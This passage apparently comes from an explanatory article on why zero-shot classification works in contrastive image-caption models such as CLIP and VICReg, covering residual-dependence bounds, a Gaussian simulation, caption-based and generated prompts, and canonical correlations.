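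| Label | Direct accuracy | Indirect accuracy | Squared difference | Residual dependence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 100% | 100% | 0.036 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | 100% | 100% | 0.5625 | 1 | 2 |
| x3 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| z2 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For x2, the indirect predictor is 0.25 x2. This is far from the correct value but always has the correct sign, so it classifies perfectly even though a quarter of the captions have that bit wrong. The theorem gives the same bound for x1, x2 and x3, although the indirect predictor is useless only for x3. The last label is a property of the caption, so the image adds no information beyond the caption and the two predictors are identical.

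### The simulation with CLIP and VICReg

Mehta and Harchaoui tested the role of residual dependence on simulated data with two equally likely labels. Given the label, the image X and caption Z were jointly Gaussian with two coordinates each. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 controlled how the caption related to the image and the label, without changing how accurately the image alone predicts the label (about 68%). At θ = 1, the image and label are independent given the caption. This holds exactly only after removing an extra factor from the printed formula for the caption means.

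Small encoders trained on 10,000 pairs, once with CLIP's loss and once with VICReg's, classified by inner product using 500 prompts from the true distribution. As θ approached 1, the accuracy of CLIP, VICReg and the exact indirect predictor approached that of the direct predictor. Zero-shot classification therefore also worked with VICReg, as expected from a loss that matches coordinates across branches.

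The simulation does not isolate the effect of residual dependence, however, because raising θ from 0 to 1 also raises the within-class correlation between matching coordinates of X and Z from 0 to roughly 0.75. At θ = 0, image and caption are almost independent, so no loss could learn much from the pairs. The improvement could come from stronger dependence between image and caption, from weaker residual dependence, or from both.

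### Better prompts for the same encoders

The experiments on prompts are cleaner because the encoders stay fixed, which also fixes every measure of dependence between A and B. Mehta and Harchaoui used ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions. They tested three CLIP models with modest ImageNet accuracy, between 28% and 34%, on three tasks of 50 classes each. They replaced 18 standard templates, such as "photo of a ___", with the averaged embeddings of real captions from held-out images of each class. These caption-based prompts have no prompt bias in the theorem's sense.

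Real captions overtook the templates at about 10 per class. Accuracy levelled off at about 100 per class, and the largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, for a ResNet-50 on one of the tasks. Only 100 captions per class were available, so it is unclear whether more would have helped.

Real captions for each class are rarely available, so they also generated prompts with a small Llama 3 language model. On a texture dataset, these prompts raised top-five accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points for two of the models. On a flower dataset, a single template that mentioned "a type of flower" often did better than the generated prompts. A further theorem separates two reasons for such differences. Using a limited number of prompts, M, causes an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but using prompts that do not resemble the training captions causes an error that adding more of them does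 not remove.

### Which tasks strong dependence helps

Li and colleagues proved in 2026 that a contrastive loss close to its minimum guarantees near-optimal ranking of captions. This guarantee extends to labels only as far as captions determine them.

The canonical correlations σ_k determine how well any method can predict a label from the image when the label is a function of the caption. Such a label, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, is a sum of c_k g_k(Z), where the g_k are the singular functions, and the image can explain Σ_k c_k² σ_k² of its variance. In the two-bit example this is 81% for z1, 25% for z2 and 20.25% for their product, and the three shares add up to the mean square contingency. A high contingency guarantees that images predict some properties of captions well, but these may not include the property that a particular task needs.

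This guarantee does not cover a label that depends on information in the image that is missing from the caption. If captions copied the first two bits without error, the mutual information between image and caption would rise from 0.902 to 2 bits, but zero-shot accuracy on x3 would still be 50%.
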